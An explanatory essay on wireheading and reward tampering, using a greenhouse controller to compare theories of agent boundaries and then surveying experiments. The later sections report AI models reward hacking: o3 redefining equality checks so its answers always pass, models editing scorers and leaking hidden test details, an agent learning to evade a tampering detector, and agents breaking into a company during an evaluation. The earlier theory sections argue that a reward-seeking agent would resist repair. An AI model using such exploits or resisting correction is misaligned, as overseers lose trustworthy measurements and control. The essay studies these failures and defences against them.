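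Heating is the best choice only under the goal about the air. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the same gap with an agent that should put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives camera images and a reward when a human observer presses a button, but the designer wants one apricot to actually be on the plate.

Warming the thermometer and overwriting the register both tamper with the input to the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The paper distinguishes this from tampering with the reward function itself. The controller would tamper with its reward function if it rewrote the code that turns the register's number into a score, so that 10 counted as 100.

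A boundary separates environmental states from internal states, with actions and observations passing between them. A formal description with these four parts is called a Cartesian world model, and goals can be classified by which part they are about. An agent that cares about the number of paperclips in existence has a goal about environmental states. A robot that wants only to twitch has a goal about actions. An agent with a goal about observations might build itself a virtual reality, and one with a goal about internal states might put wires in its own brain. People often group these two kinds of behaviour together as wireheading.

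In the greenhouse, these labels change when the boundary moves. If the boundary is at the glass, the warmth of the air is an internal state, and the grower's sensible goal belongs to the same category as wires in the brain. Heating the air has the same physical effect wherever the boundary is. A rule that forbids goals about internal states could therefore forbid the grower's goal.

Behaviour may not reveal which of these goals an agent has, just as it didn't settle the broken thermostat's goal. Until the controller discovers the lamp and its own access to the register, it will heat the air whichever of the three goals it has. Even a person who refuses to enter a perfect simulation might have a goal about observations, if they scored the experience of walking in as terrible, though it is simpler to say that they care about the world.

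A goal can also score the agent's decision rule instead of the results of its actions. A controller that seeks the grower's approval might try to get it by deception. If it instead adopts the decision rule the grower would rate highest, it has no direct reason to trick the grower, because the grower would rate an openly manipulative rule poorly. But it might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

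### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask which kinds of agent would fool their own senses if they could. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program. The box runs the program on the environment's output, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any other, including one that ignores the environment.

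An agent that seeks reward will program the box to show it the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It may be unsure whether the box exists. Let P be its probability that it does, and let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare a lower limit on the value of using the box with an upper limit on the value of leaving it alone:

```
using the box:      more than  P × 1
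leaving it alone:   less than  P × r + (1 − P) × 1
```

The agent will therefore use the box by the time P, its probability that the box exists, exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is its average reward without the box. It needs to be at most about 67% sure that the box exists if r is 0.5, and at most about 91% sure if r is 0.9. A higher r delays the agent's use of the box but doesn't prevent it, because exploring can make the agent more certain that the box exists.

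An agent with a goal about its observations may start using the delusion box much sooner. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets its reward once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each extra step halves the reward's value. If the shortest convincing sequence of fake observations takes three steps and the real task takes ten, the agent will use the box by the time the probability it assigns to the box exceeds 2^−7 (about 0.8%). An agent whose goal is to predict its own observations will also use the box, to make them easy to predict.

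Ring and Orseau's fourth agent maximizes knowledge, which they measure by how improbable its history was under its original beliefs. They argue that the optimal version of this agent won't use the box consistently, because it can't learn about the world from observations it has made up. Its goal is still a function of its history, so a goal about inputs doesn't always lead to delusion. That depends on whether the agent can meet the goal with inputs it supplies itself. This result is little help to the grower, who needs a controller that keeps the greenhouse warm.

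Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs. They also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent's code is a useless program, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. It can get full reward from the box for as long as it exists, so it only needs its code to stay intact. An agent whose goal is about its inputs can therefore still do a lot to the world. For example, a controller that had learned to overwrite its register might have a reason to stop the grower from repairing it.

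### Scoring a learned model

People can usually avoid this kind of delusion. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes thinking about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. He judges this from his mental model of the world, which he has built from observations but which is distinct from what he currently observes. A film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

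Hibbard proposes that an AI agent should also work in two steps. It first infers a model from its history of actions and observations, then computes its utility from the model. If q is the most probable model given the history h, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states, the utility is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The agent scores each way the hidden world might be and weights each score by the probability that the world is that way. The designer writes a specification of the goal, which might include text or pictures, and an algorithm finds the part of the learned model that fits. The designer can't refer directly to a variable in the model because nobody knows in advance what the model will look like. In Hibbard's example, the goal is that John Smith is healthy, and the agent has to work out which part of its model represents John Smith and which property represents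 his health.

To show that such an agent would avoid the delusion box, Hibbard constructs a small world with three hidden variables, each true or false. Left alone, they usually cycle through seven combinations, but at each step one variable has a 1% chance of taking the opposite of the value the pattern requires. The agent observes two of the variables and can replace both observations with any values it chooses. It scores 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

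During a training period, the agent learns how this world works. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't explain a cycle of seven. The cycle also usually keeps its place while the agent is faking its observations. The agent concludes that a third variable exists, and the specification applies to that variable. From then on, the agent's score depends on how well it guesses a variable it never sees.

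The agent doesn't use the box because its guesses about the unseen variable are more accurate without it. Without the box, the guess is always right, because the unseen variable repeats the value that one of the observed variables had a step earlier. With the box on, the agent has to extrapolate, and the occasional random changes accumulate. By the rules Hibbard gives, the guess would be right about 96% of the time after eight steps in the box and 72% after 71 steps, and would eventually fall to 50%.

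This is an argument from examples, as Hibbard says, and doesn't prove that all agents of this type avoid delusion. It also relies on the world being unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so the box does it no harm. The box doesn't help it either, because false observations don't change the variable its goal is about. Such an agent is indifferent to the box, whereas a reward-seeking agent has a reason to use it.

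The method also needs the specification to match exactly one thing in the agent's model. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will fail in simpler and more urgent ways than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a good reply when the agent's predictions are wrong, but it doesn't cover a model that predicts every observation correctly while the goal is attached to the wrong part of it.

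### A sandwich, a picture of one, and a simulation

That failure is central to what MIRI's researchers call the problem of generalizable environmental goals. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine training a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The system might find an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this trick from success. Better sensors would make the trick harder, but Taylor et al. doubt they would be enough for a highly capable system.

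They suggest starting with a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a person has put one there while the system watched. The system's utility for any other state S then depends on how similar S is to G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

Here φ reduces the system's very detailed description of the world to a short list of numbers. Everything depends on which details φ keeps. Taylor et al. compare three states:

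| State | What the system has done | Could later observations reveal the difference from a real sandwich? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Put a sandwich in the room | There is no difference |
| B | Put a printed picture before the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricked the person | Yes, if it moves the camera |
| C | Replaced its sensors with a simulation of a room with a sandwich | No |

If the designer trains φ to predict future observations, φ should separate A from B, since moving the camera would reveal the paper. But A and C lead to the same observations whatever the system does next, so φ may treat them as the same state.

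Taylor et al. suggest looking at the past as well. Just before the system enters the simulation, it could turn round and see an empty table, so φ should place that moment far from A. If the designer also prevents φ from changing much in one step, the first moment in the simulation must be far from A too. For example, if the moment before the simulation is 10 units from A and φ can change by at most 1 unit per step, the first simulated moment is at least 9 units from A and its utility is at most −81.

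Taylor et al. say that this idea needs more work, and it has an obvious gap. The limit applies to each step, so after nine more steps in the simulation φ could have drifted all the way to the goal. A system that valued the long run would be willing to wait. While the system remains in the simulation, the designer needs φ to preserve the fact that it entered one, but predicting observations accurately doesn't require this.

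### A goal that depends on a learned boundary

Now let the greenhouse controller learn whether its thermometer is part of itself. The grower has told it to care about the first thing outside its boundary. If the thermometer is part of the controller, that is the air. If it isn't, that is the thermometer's reading. Let p be the controller's probability that the thermometer is part of itself. The expected scores are:

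```
heat the air:             17p + 17(1 − p) = 17
warm the thermometer:      9p + 24(1 − p) = 24 − 15p
overwrite the register:   10p + 10(1 − p) = 10
```

The controller heats the air only if 17 is more than 24 − 15p, so p must exceed 7/15, or about 47%. If p is 60%, it heats the air, because warming the thermometer is worth only 15. If p is 20%, it warms the thermometer, which is worth 21.

The threshold rises with the power of the lamp. If the lamp could bring the reading to 40, the controller would need to be more than 73% sure that the thermometer was part of itself before it chose to heat the air. At a reading of 100, it would need to be more than 91% sure. The grower can lower the threshold to 20% by giving no extra credit for readings above 20, which makes warming the thermometer worth 19 − 10p.

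These sums give a degree of air temperature and a degree on the thermometer equal weight. A designer need not weight them equally, because they are scores for two different goals. But a controller that is uncertain about its boundary, and whose goal depends on that boundary, needs some way to weigh one score against the other.

### Does the boundary have to come first?

One argument holds that the idea of a change in the world presupposes a boundary, so the designer must fix something before the agent can learn anything. Versions of this premise appear in the literature on agency. Barandiaran and colleagues treat being a distinct individual as a precondition for the other conditions of agency, since a source of activity or a goal has to belong to some system. Abel and colleagues write that a system must be the source of its own action "once we have chosen a boundary".

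Neither account supports the conclusion that a designer must fix the boundary. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a boundary drawn by an outsider isn't enough. If an observer has to separate the agent from its surroundings, that observer must also be an agent and needs another observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. They avoid this regress by requiring the agent to draw its own boundary, as a living cell does when it produces and repairs its membrane. The cell must do this continually, because its activity maintains the boundary it needs in order to act.

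In Abel and colleagues' account, an outside observer chooses the boundary and can choose again. So the argument shows that anyone who asks whether a system caused a change needs some boundary at that moment, but not that the boundary must be permanent or come before experience.

The argument is even weaker for the requirement that agents pursue changes in the world. The statement "the air around the tomatoes is at 20 °C" doesn't mention the controller, and its truth doesn't depend on where anyone draws the boundary. Flint's optimising systems have target states but no division into agent and environment, so a target can be defined without a boundary. The controller needs a list of actions before it can choose how to reach the target, but it can revise that list while the target stays the same.

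### Does the boundary have to be learned?

The opposite argument is that a designer may fix the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the grower believes that the thermometer is sealed inside the controller's casing, and sets p to 1 so that the controller's goal will always be about the air. But the installer has hung the thermometer outside on a long cable, and the software treats anything beyond the casing as part of the environment. The goal is then about the thermometer's reading, and the controller switches on the lamp. According to this argument, the controller could have avoided the mistake only by learning where its boundary was.

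No published source seems to make this argument outright, so it is best treated as analysis. Hibbard comes closest, arguing that a goal must be linked to structures in the agent's learned model and that these links may change as the model improves. But he discusses learning about the environment, and his agent's actions and observations are fixed from the start.

The example doesn't quite support the argument either. If the controller learned that the thermometer was outside its casing, it would have an accurate boundary but would still switch on the lamp, because its goal concerns the first thing outside. The grower's mistake was to define the goal in terms of the boundary. An instruction that named the air would have worked with either wiring.

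Learning the boundary also helps a controller interpret its inputs. Suppose it stores the number 30 in the register every hour as part of a calibration routine, but doesn't represent the fact that it wrote the number itself. It will treat the 30 as a measurement, conclude that the air is hot, and turn off the heater. The error is in its beliefs rather than its goal. To correct them, it has to learn which changes in the register come from the air and which come from its own writing.

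### Reaching a goal by redrawing oneself

The most worrying argument is that an agent able to revise its boundary might satisfy its goal by changing what it counts as itself. A related argument appears in discussions of Cartesian world models. An agent might have a goal about its own decision rule. If it came to see itself as the whole universe, that rule would include everything that happens, and its goal would become a goal about the environment. The agent might also come to see becoming a different kind of agent as one of its available actions. The greenhouse version that follows is analysis, not a published result.

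Suppose the instructions define the thermometer as part of the controller for as long as a bracket holds it to the casing. The controller knows that the bracket is closed, so p is 1 and its best score is 17, from heating the air. But it can open the bracket for a penalty of 1. The thermometer is then no longer part of the controller, and the goal applies to the reading instead. Warming the thermometer now scores 24, or 23 after the penalty. A controller that judges future outcomes by the boundary it will have then will open the bracket.

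The controller hasn't deceived itself at any point. Its belief that the thermometer is separate is now true, so more accurate learning would not have stopped it. The controller's ability to change the fact on which its goal depends causes the problem.

It is easier to guard against the controller changing its own beliefs. Suppose p is 0.8, and the controller could run a rigged test that always reports that the thermometer is separate. It would then warm the thermometer and believe that it had scored 24. But if it judges this plan by its present beliefs, the expected score is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 24, or 12, which is less than the 17 it can get from heating. An honest test has an 80% chance of leading to a score of 17 and a 20% chance of leading to 24, for an average of 18.4. The controller therefore has a reason to run honest tests but not rigged ones.

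The agent can deal with the bracket in the same way, by judging the plan with its present boundary. The thermometer is still part of the agent when it chooses, so the goal is about the air. The plan scores 10 for the air, minus 1 for the bracket and 1 for the lamp, for a total of 8, far below 17. Hibbard proves a general result of this kind: under some common assumptions, agents that could modify their utility functions will choose not to. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he also proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. He intends it to stop an agent from changing people to make them easier to please, but a designer could use the same device to stop an agent from changing itself.

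But if the controller always evaluates its future by the boundary it has now, its goal will still be about the air even after the thermometer really has become separate. The controller can keep learning about its boundary, but what it learns will no longer affect its goal.

### Changing the world or changing one's mind

According to active inference, an agent has strong expectations about what it will observe, and it reduces its surprise either by updating its model or by acting to make those expectations come true. People expect to be well hydrated, for example, and they drink to stay that way.

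An agent's surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what it observes. Suppose the controller gives a probability of 1/2 to readings near 20 and 1/1024 to readings near 10. On a cold morning, when the reading is near 10, its surprise is 10 bits. It can reduce that to 1 bit by heating the air, by switching on the lamp, or by raising the probability it gives to readings near 10 to 1/2, so minimising surprise doesn't by itself favour heating.

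For expectations to work as goals, some of them have to resist revision. Evolution may have given people a stubborn expectation of being hydrated, but other expectations are more flexible. Someone who thinks of themselves as successful could test this by applying to a famous university, or protect the belief by deciding that its courses aren't very interesting. Even a stubborn expectation about observations is a goal about inputs, so an agent with one may readily use a delusion box.

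A 2026 proposal keeps the link between goals and expectations but moves the expectations into the agent's self-model. It defines an agent's goals as events that the agent considers likely only because it will act to bring them about. Suppose the controller assigns a 95% probability to the air being at 20 °C by morning, but would assign 2% if it were going to do nothing. Warm air is then one of its goals. Sunrise isn't, because the controller expects it whether or not it acts. Similarly, I am sure I would get hungry if I didn't eat, but getting hungry that way isn't one of my goals, because I don't expect to go without food.

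This definition treats an agent as a source of change, since a goal has to depend on what the agent does. It also lets the agent learn which events count as goals. But it wrongly counts some side effects as goals. The controller expects a higher electricity bill only because it will run the heater, so the bill would qualify. The definition also excludes goals the agent doesn't expect to reach, such as the summit for a climber who gives herself a 10% chance of getting there.

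The definition doesn't separate goals about the world from goals about inputs either. A controller that plans to overwrite its register with the number 30 expects to find 30 there only because of what it is about to do. The definition therefore counts 30 in the register as a goal, just as it counts warm air.

### Fixing what the goal refers to

A designer can combine parts of these proposals by fixing what the goal refers to and letting the agent learn its boundary. The grower could warm the greenhouse with a portable stove, check the air beside the tomatoes with a separate thermometer, and mark that morning as an example of success, much as Taylor et al. mark the state with the sandwich. The grower could also add a written specification, as Hibbard suggests. The controller would then build a model of the greenhouse that includes the controller, and look for the quantity that fits the examples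 and the specification.

If the controller finds the air, the three actions score 17, 9 and 10 wherever it draws its boundary. It still chooses to heat if it treats the thermometer as part of itself or the register as outside itself.

The controller may not identify the air as what the grower meant. In every example the air and the separate thermometer agreed, and perhaps the controller's own thermometer did too. If q is the controller's probability that the grower meant the air and not the reading, heating is the better choice only if q is above 7/15, by the same arithmetic as before. But the controller can no longer change the answer by opening a bracket, because what the grower meant that morning is a fact about the past. It does have a reason to find out what the grower meant, for instance by asking for an example in which the air is warm and its own thermometer is cold.

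The reference may also need repair as the model improves. "The temperature of the air" picks out one number in a simple model. In a better model, the air is warm under the roof and cold near the floor, and the specification no longer determines which layer counts. An agent that cared about three-dimensional objects would face the same problem on a larger scale if it discovered that the world had four dimensions. Hibbard expects such references to change with the model, but he assumes an algorithm for matching specifications to models and doesn't describe how it would work. Some theories of embedded agents also restrict which goals about the world an agent can have, as the monotonicity principle does.

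The grower may have fixed the wrong goal, since warm air matters only because the tomatoes need it. Taylor et al. describe work by Everitt and Hutter in which an agent treats its rewards as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. Such a controller would take the grower's complaint about wilting plants as evidence that it had misunderstood the instruction. But Taylor et al. point out that the designer must still provide a way to represent the world and a prior over possible goals that will lead the agent to the intended one as it learns more.

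## What experiments show about fixed and learned boundaries

So far, the greenhouse controller has overwritten its register only in calculations. Since 2019, researchers have built agents that can tamper with their own rewards and have recorded their behavior. Other researchers have built machines that learn what their own bodies are like. The two kinds of experiment test different things, and nobody seems to have combined them.

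### Simulated agents with access to their own rewards

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, started with AIXI, which can act only on its environment, and opened up one part of the agent at a time. They used computable approximations of AIXI that plan by sampling possible futures, and placed them in square grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. Somewhere in each grid was a dispenser that often paid a high reward. The grid also contained a blue tile that altered the agent when it stepped there. The researchers tried four versions:

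| What the blue tile altered | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | Every reward was about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the program could safely handle |
| The reward function | Every state of the world counted as worth the maximum |
| The observations | The agent saw gold all around it, wherever it went |
| The observation function | Every tile looked as though it contained gold |

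Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed it. Majha and colleagues had predicted this from their diagrams of cause and effect. An agent has a reason to fake its observations only if its reward depends on them, and they argue that in the real world it always does.

Majha and colleagues also considered an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs about the world, similar to the one Hibbard proposed. Such an agent might edit the part of its memory that stores its beliefs, or the code that updates them. They didn't simulate this agent, and they say it is unclear whether an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to make such edits.

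The simulations made tampering easy. The agent knew the map from the start, except for the dispenser's location, and could walk to the blue tile like any other. The reward of 10¹⁶ was far larger than anything the agent could earn without tampering, so a competent planner had a strong incentive to go there. The paper gives no tampering rates. It also assumes an objective fact about which channels carry actions and observations, so the agents never had to work out where their boundaries were.

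### Feedback made of movable blocks

A year later, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described a three-dimensional simulated world, built at the AI company DeepMind, that has no separate reward channel. The agent's feedback is in a register made of two blocks, whose distance apart along one axis represents a number. The blocks obey the same physics as everything else, so the agent can push them or carry them away. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, but moving the other corrupts all later readings.

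In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agents' task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the number in the register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

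| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| From rewards in the register | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| From approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| From approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| From rewards it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent in the top row went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent in the bottom row had no reason to touch the blocks, yet it disturbed them enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from failing to maintain the feedback mechanism. A tampering rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for an agent that has no reason to tamper.

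The detector caught every tampering episode when Uesato and colleagues tested it on an agent that already tampered. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one slightly, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval worked best with a register the agent could alter. It replaces rewards with a supervisor's opinion of how good an action is overall. At each step the agent chooses two actions independently, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. Suppose collecting an apple deserves a score of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but pushing a block adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. An agent that learns about the action it has just taken sees 1 for the apple and 10 for the push. If it asks about a separate action, and pushes a block half the time, the pushes add an average of 5 to both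 answers. It sees 6 for the apple and 5 for the push, so it learns to collect apples.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every answer. A block jammed in one position would break this condition, because every action would then get the same score. The simulated supervisor was also unusually reliable, since its judgements came from a network that had trained on the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues averaged most results over only two training runs, and the standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three runs. Still, they changed how the agent learned from its feedback, and their best agent then tampered no more often than one with secure rewards, although it had no information about where its boundary was.

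### Language models and their scorers

Those agents learned from scratch in small worlds, but more recent experiments mostly test language models that write and run code, often with access to the scoring program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one case, it redefined the operation that tests whether two values are equal, so that its answers always counted as correct.

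On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, which may have prompted cheating and made it easier. But METR notes that these tasks were also harder and used different software to run the model, so visibility may not explain the whole difference.

o3 received no reward from these scores. METR believes it had learned to cheat during training, when scores did affect its reward, and carried the habit over. The comparison with Ring and Orseau's delusion box is therefore loose, because o3 was altering somebody else's measurement and not its own inputs. Nor did it always misunderstand the task. When METR asked whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

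Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference in METR's tests on one task. A small reproduction, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found cheating in all ten runs, and in three of ten with an instruction that gave the model more context. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that wording can matter.

Many of these exploits don't involve tampering. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) separates tampering, which changes the code or state used for evaluation, from exploits such as reading leaked answers or faking a step of the work. Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the share of runs with any exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Skipped or faked steps made up 31% of exploits and leaked answers another 24%, so tampering accounted for less than half.

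Thaman then tested a more strictly enforced boundary, using a hardened environment that protected the evaluation files, restricted what the model could read and checked each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed almost as many tasks (82.8%, down from 83.2%). This is good evidence for fixing a boundary in the software as well as in the theory. However, the detection rules may miss new kinds of exploit, and all 13 models used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks, even though the opportunities were the same.

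A boundary can also protect one part of a system while leaving another exposed. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave models machine-learning tasks in which they could edit both their own program and the script that scored it. They tested two scripted attacks, rewriting the scorer and training on the test data. Locking the scorer stopped only the first, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the second. Using both defences together stopped both attacks.

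When the models acted without a script, they edited the scorer in half of the episodes. None of these edits affected the score when a clean copy of the scorer outside the workspace computed it, though the extra checks made runs about 25% to 31% longer. The experiment used two openly available models, one of them very small, and counted any change to the scorer as an attempt at tampering. The results are therefore better evidence about the defence than about the models' intentions.

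In 2026, cheating began to obscure how capable a model was. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
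|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Its standard method gives 11.3 hours, but that figure also depends on detecting the cheating. In METR's examples, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests, and extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model didn't change the scorer, but it obtained information that the evaluators had meant to keep on their side of the boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated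 and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### High scores without crossing a boundary

A model can also get a misleading score while staying within its permitted interface. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to predict values in a table, with a read-only program to score their predictions. In one task, each row belonged to a source, such as a user or device, and each source shifted the value by a fixed amount that couldn't be predicted from the other columns. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up each source's average. This improved the public score but failed on a hidden test with new sources.

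Two language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of all runs, and 82.5% of runs on this task, as reward hacking. Securing the scorer more tightly wouldn't have helped, because the shortcut was in data the agents were supposed to use. The public score was a poor measure of the goal, which was to make predictions that also held for new data.

Prasad and colleagues added a rule against such shortcuts in half the runs, which partly answers the objection that looking up an average is a sensible response to an instruction to maximise the public score. The rule lowered the average cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points, to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for much of that drop, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the rule than without it.

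Confusion about the task can produce similar numbers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of simple grid worlds from 2017 into text for language models. In one, an agent can water tomatoes or move to a square that acts like a small delusion box, making all the tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on a hidden measure of real watering.

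However, the prompts didn't explain the goal, and the observed score was well below the possible maximum of about 55, so the model wasn't exploiting the square very effectively. In another world, telling a model the goal raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, but the model still didn't complete the task reliably. In a third, a model got a nearly perfect hidden score for allowing someone to shut it down, but only because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether a model has tampered, misunderstood its goal or behaved safely by accident.

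### Robots that learn their own shape

Robotics offers more direct evidence that a machine can learn something about its own boundary. For *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot that began without a plan of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several body plans that could explain the readings. It then chose the movement for which the plans' predictions differed most. If one plan predicted a tilt of 5 degrees and another 20, for example, a single test could count strongly against one of them.

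After 16 movements, the robot used its best plan of its own body to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's predictions stopped matching its readings, so it revised the plan and found a new way of walking. It could not have done this with a fixed description of its original body.

*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that learned something even closer to a boundary. Cameras recorded the arm's shape in many positions, and a neural network learned to predict from the joint angles whether the arm occupied any given point in space. The edge of the arm is where the prediction changes from yes to no. The model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace, enough to plan movements around obstacles and to detect damage. But its training data described only the arm's surface, so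 the researchers had already separated the robot from the rest of the laboratory.

Newer systems need less help. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) used brief video of a robot's movements to teach it a model of its own shape and motion. In *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filmed robots carrying out random commands. Their network learned how far each point on the robot would move in response to a small change in each motor, and could then control the robot using a single camera. The method worked even on soft robots without internal sensors. If we defined the body as whatever responds to commands in this way, a cup would be part of the robot while the gripper held it, much like the stick in Bohr's example.

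All these robots learn models of their bodies, but their interfaces are fixed, like those of the automata in *The World Is Bigger!* The four-legged robot can discover that a leg has become shorter, but not that a signal listed as a sensor reading comes from a memory register it has been writing to. These experiments are good evidence that a machine can learn the physical extent of its body, but they don't test whether it can learn what should count as an action or an observation.

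### Learning what is controllable

Even without a physical body, an agent in a video game can learn which parts of the screen it controls. One method trains a network to predict, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. Suppose the command "left" moves a character left, while a cloud drifts the same way whatever the agent does. The network has to attend to the character to predict the action.

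In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2019) used this method to find the character's location, then rewarded the agent for taking the character to new places. The agent scored more than 11,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are so rare that ordinary exploration usually fails. The designers had not told the agent which pixels were the character, but they had given it the list of controller commands.

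Knowing what it controls can also protect an agent from distractions. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) gave an agent a bonus for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. They filled 40% of its view with random noise, which never becomes predictable. An agent that tried to predict every pixel did badly, but one that used the action-guessing method learned to ignore the noise and kept exploring.

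This protection failed when the agent could control the source of the noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random picture. The agent could then produce surprises at any time, and it learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Because the agent had some control over the television, a filter that removed only uncontrollable things didn't remove the television.

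Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) gave a theoretical guarantee for a related method in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. Their network guesses an action from images that may be several steps apart, which helps it distinguish situations that look alike over a single step. The guarantee assumes that the part of the world the agent controls changes independently of everything else. The greenhouse breaks this assumption because both the controller and the sun heat the air. The assumption would often fail too for an embedded agent whose surroundings react to it.

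No published experiment seems to place agents of this kind in a world like REALab and compare them with agents that have a fixed boundary. Learning the boundary might not reduce tampering. The feedback blocks move when the agent pushes them, so an agent that correctly learned what it controlled would include them. As with the greenhouse controller, this knowledge wouldn't stop an agent whose goal was a high number in the register from pushing them.

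### A hand that isn't yours

People also learn where their bodies are, and their learning can go wrong. In Botvinick and Cohen's *Rubber Hands 'Feel' Touch That Eyes See* (1998), participants looked at a rubber hand while a screen hid one of their own. An experimenter stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with paintbrushes at the same time. Many participants said they felt the touch where they saw the brush, and the rubber hand seemed to be theirs. When they closed their eyes and pointed to the hidden hand, they tended to point too far towards the rubber one, especially if they had felt the illusion for longer.

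A common explanation is that the brain infers what belongs to the body from signals that match. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the visible hand is its own, and that seen and felt touches match 90% of the time for the person's own hand and 10% of the time for another object. Each matching stroke then multiplies the odds by 9, so after three strokes the probability is about 88%. This inference is sensible in daily life, where few objects receive exactly the same touches as a person's hand, but in the experiment an object is deliberately given those same touches.

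Participants in rubber hand experiments know that the hand is rubber but can still feel that it is part of their body, so the boundary they feel can be wrong even when their explicit beliefs about their bodies are right. A designer therefore couldn't assume that correcting one part of an agent's self-model would correct all the others.

In *Drifting Perceptual Patterns Suggest Prediction Errors Fusion Rather Than Hypothesis Selection* (2018), Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues reproduced part of the effect in a robot. The robot estimated the position of its arm by combining vision with signals from its joints, and its estimate drifted towards a false arm, much as people's estimates do. This doesn't show that the robot felt that the false arm belonged to it.

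In the human illusion, participants may be reporting partly what they think the experimenter expects rather than what they perceive. Lush (2020), in *Demand Characteristics Confound the Rubber Hand Illusion*, found that people who had only learned about the procedure could predict the usual pattern of answers.

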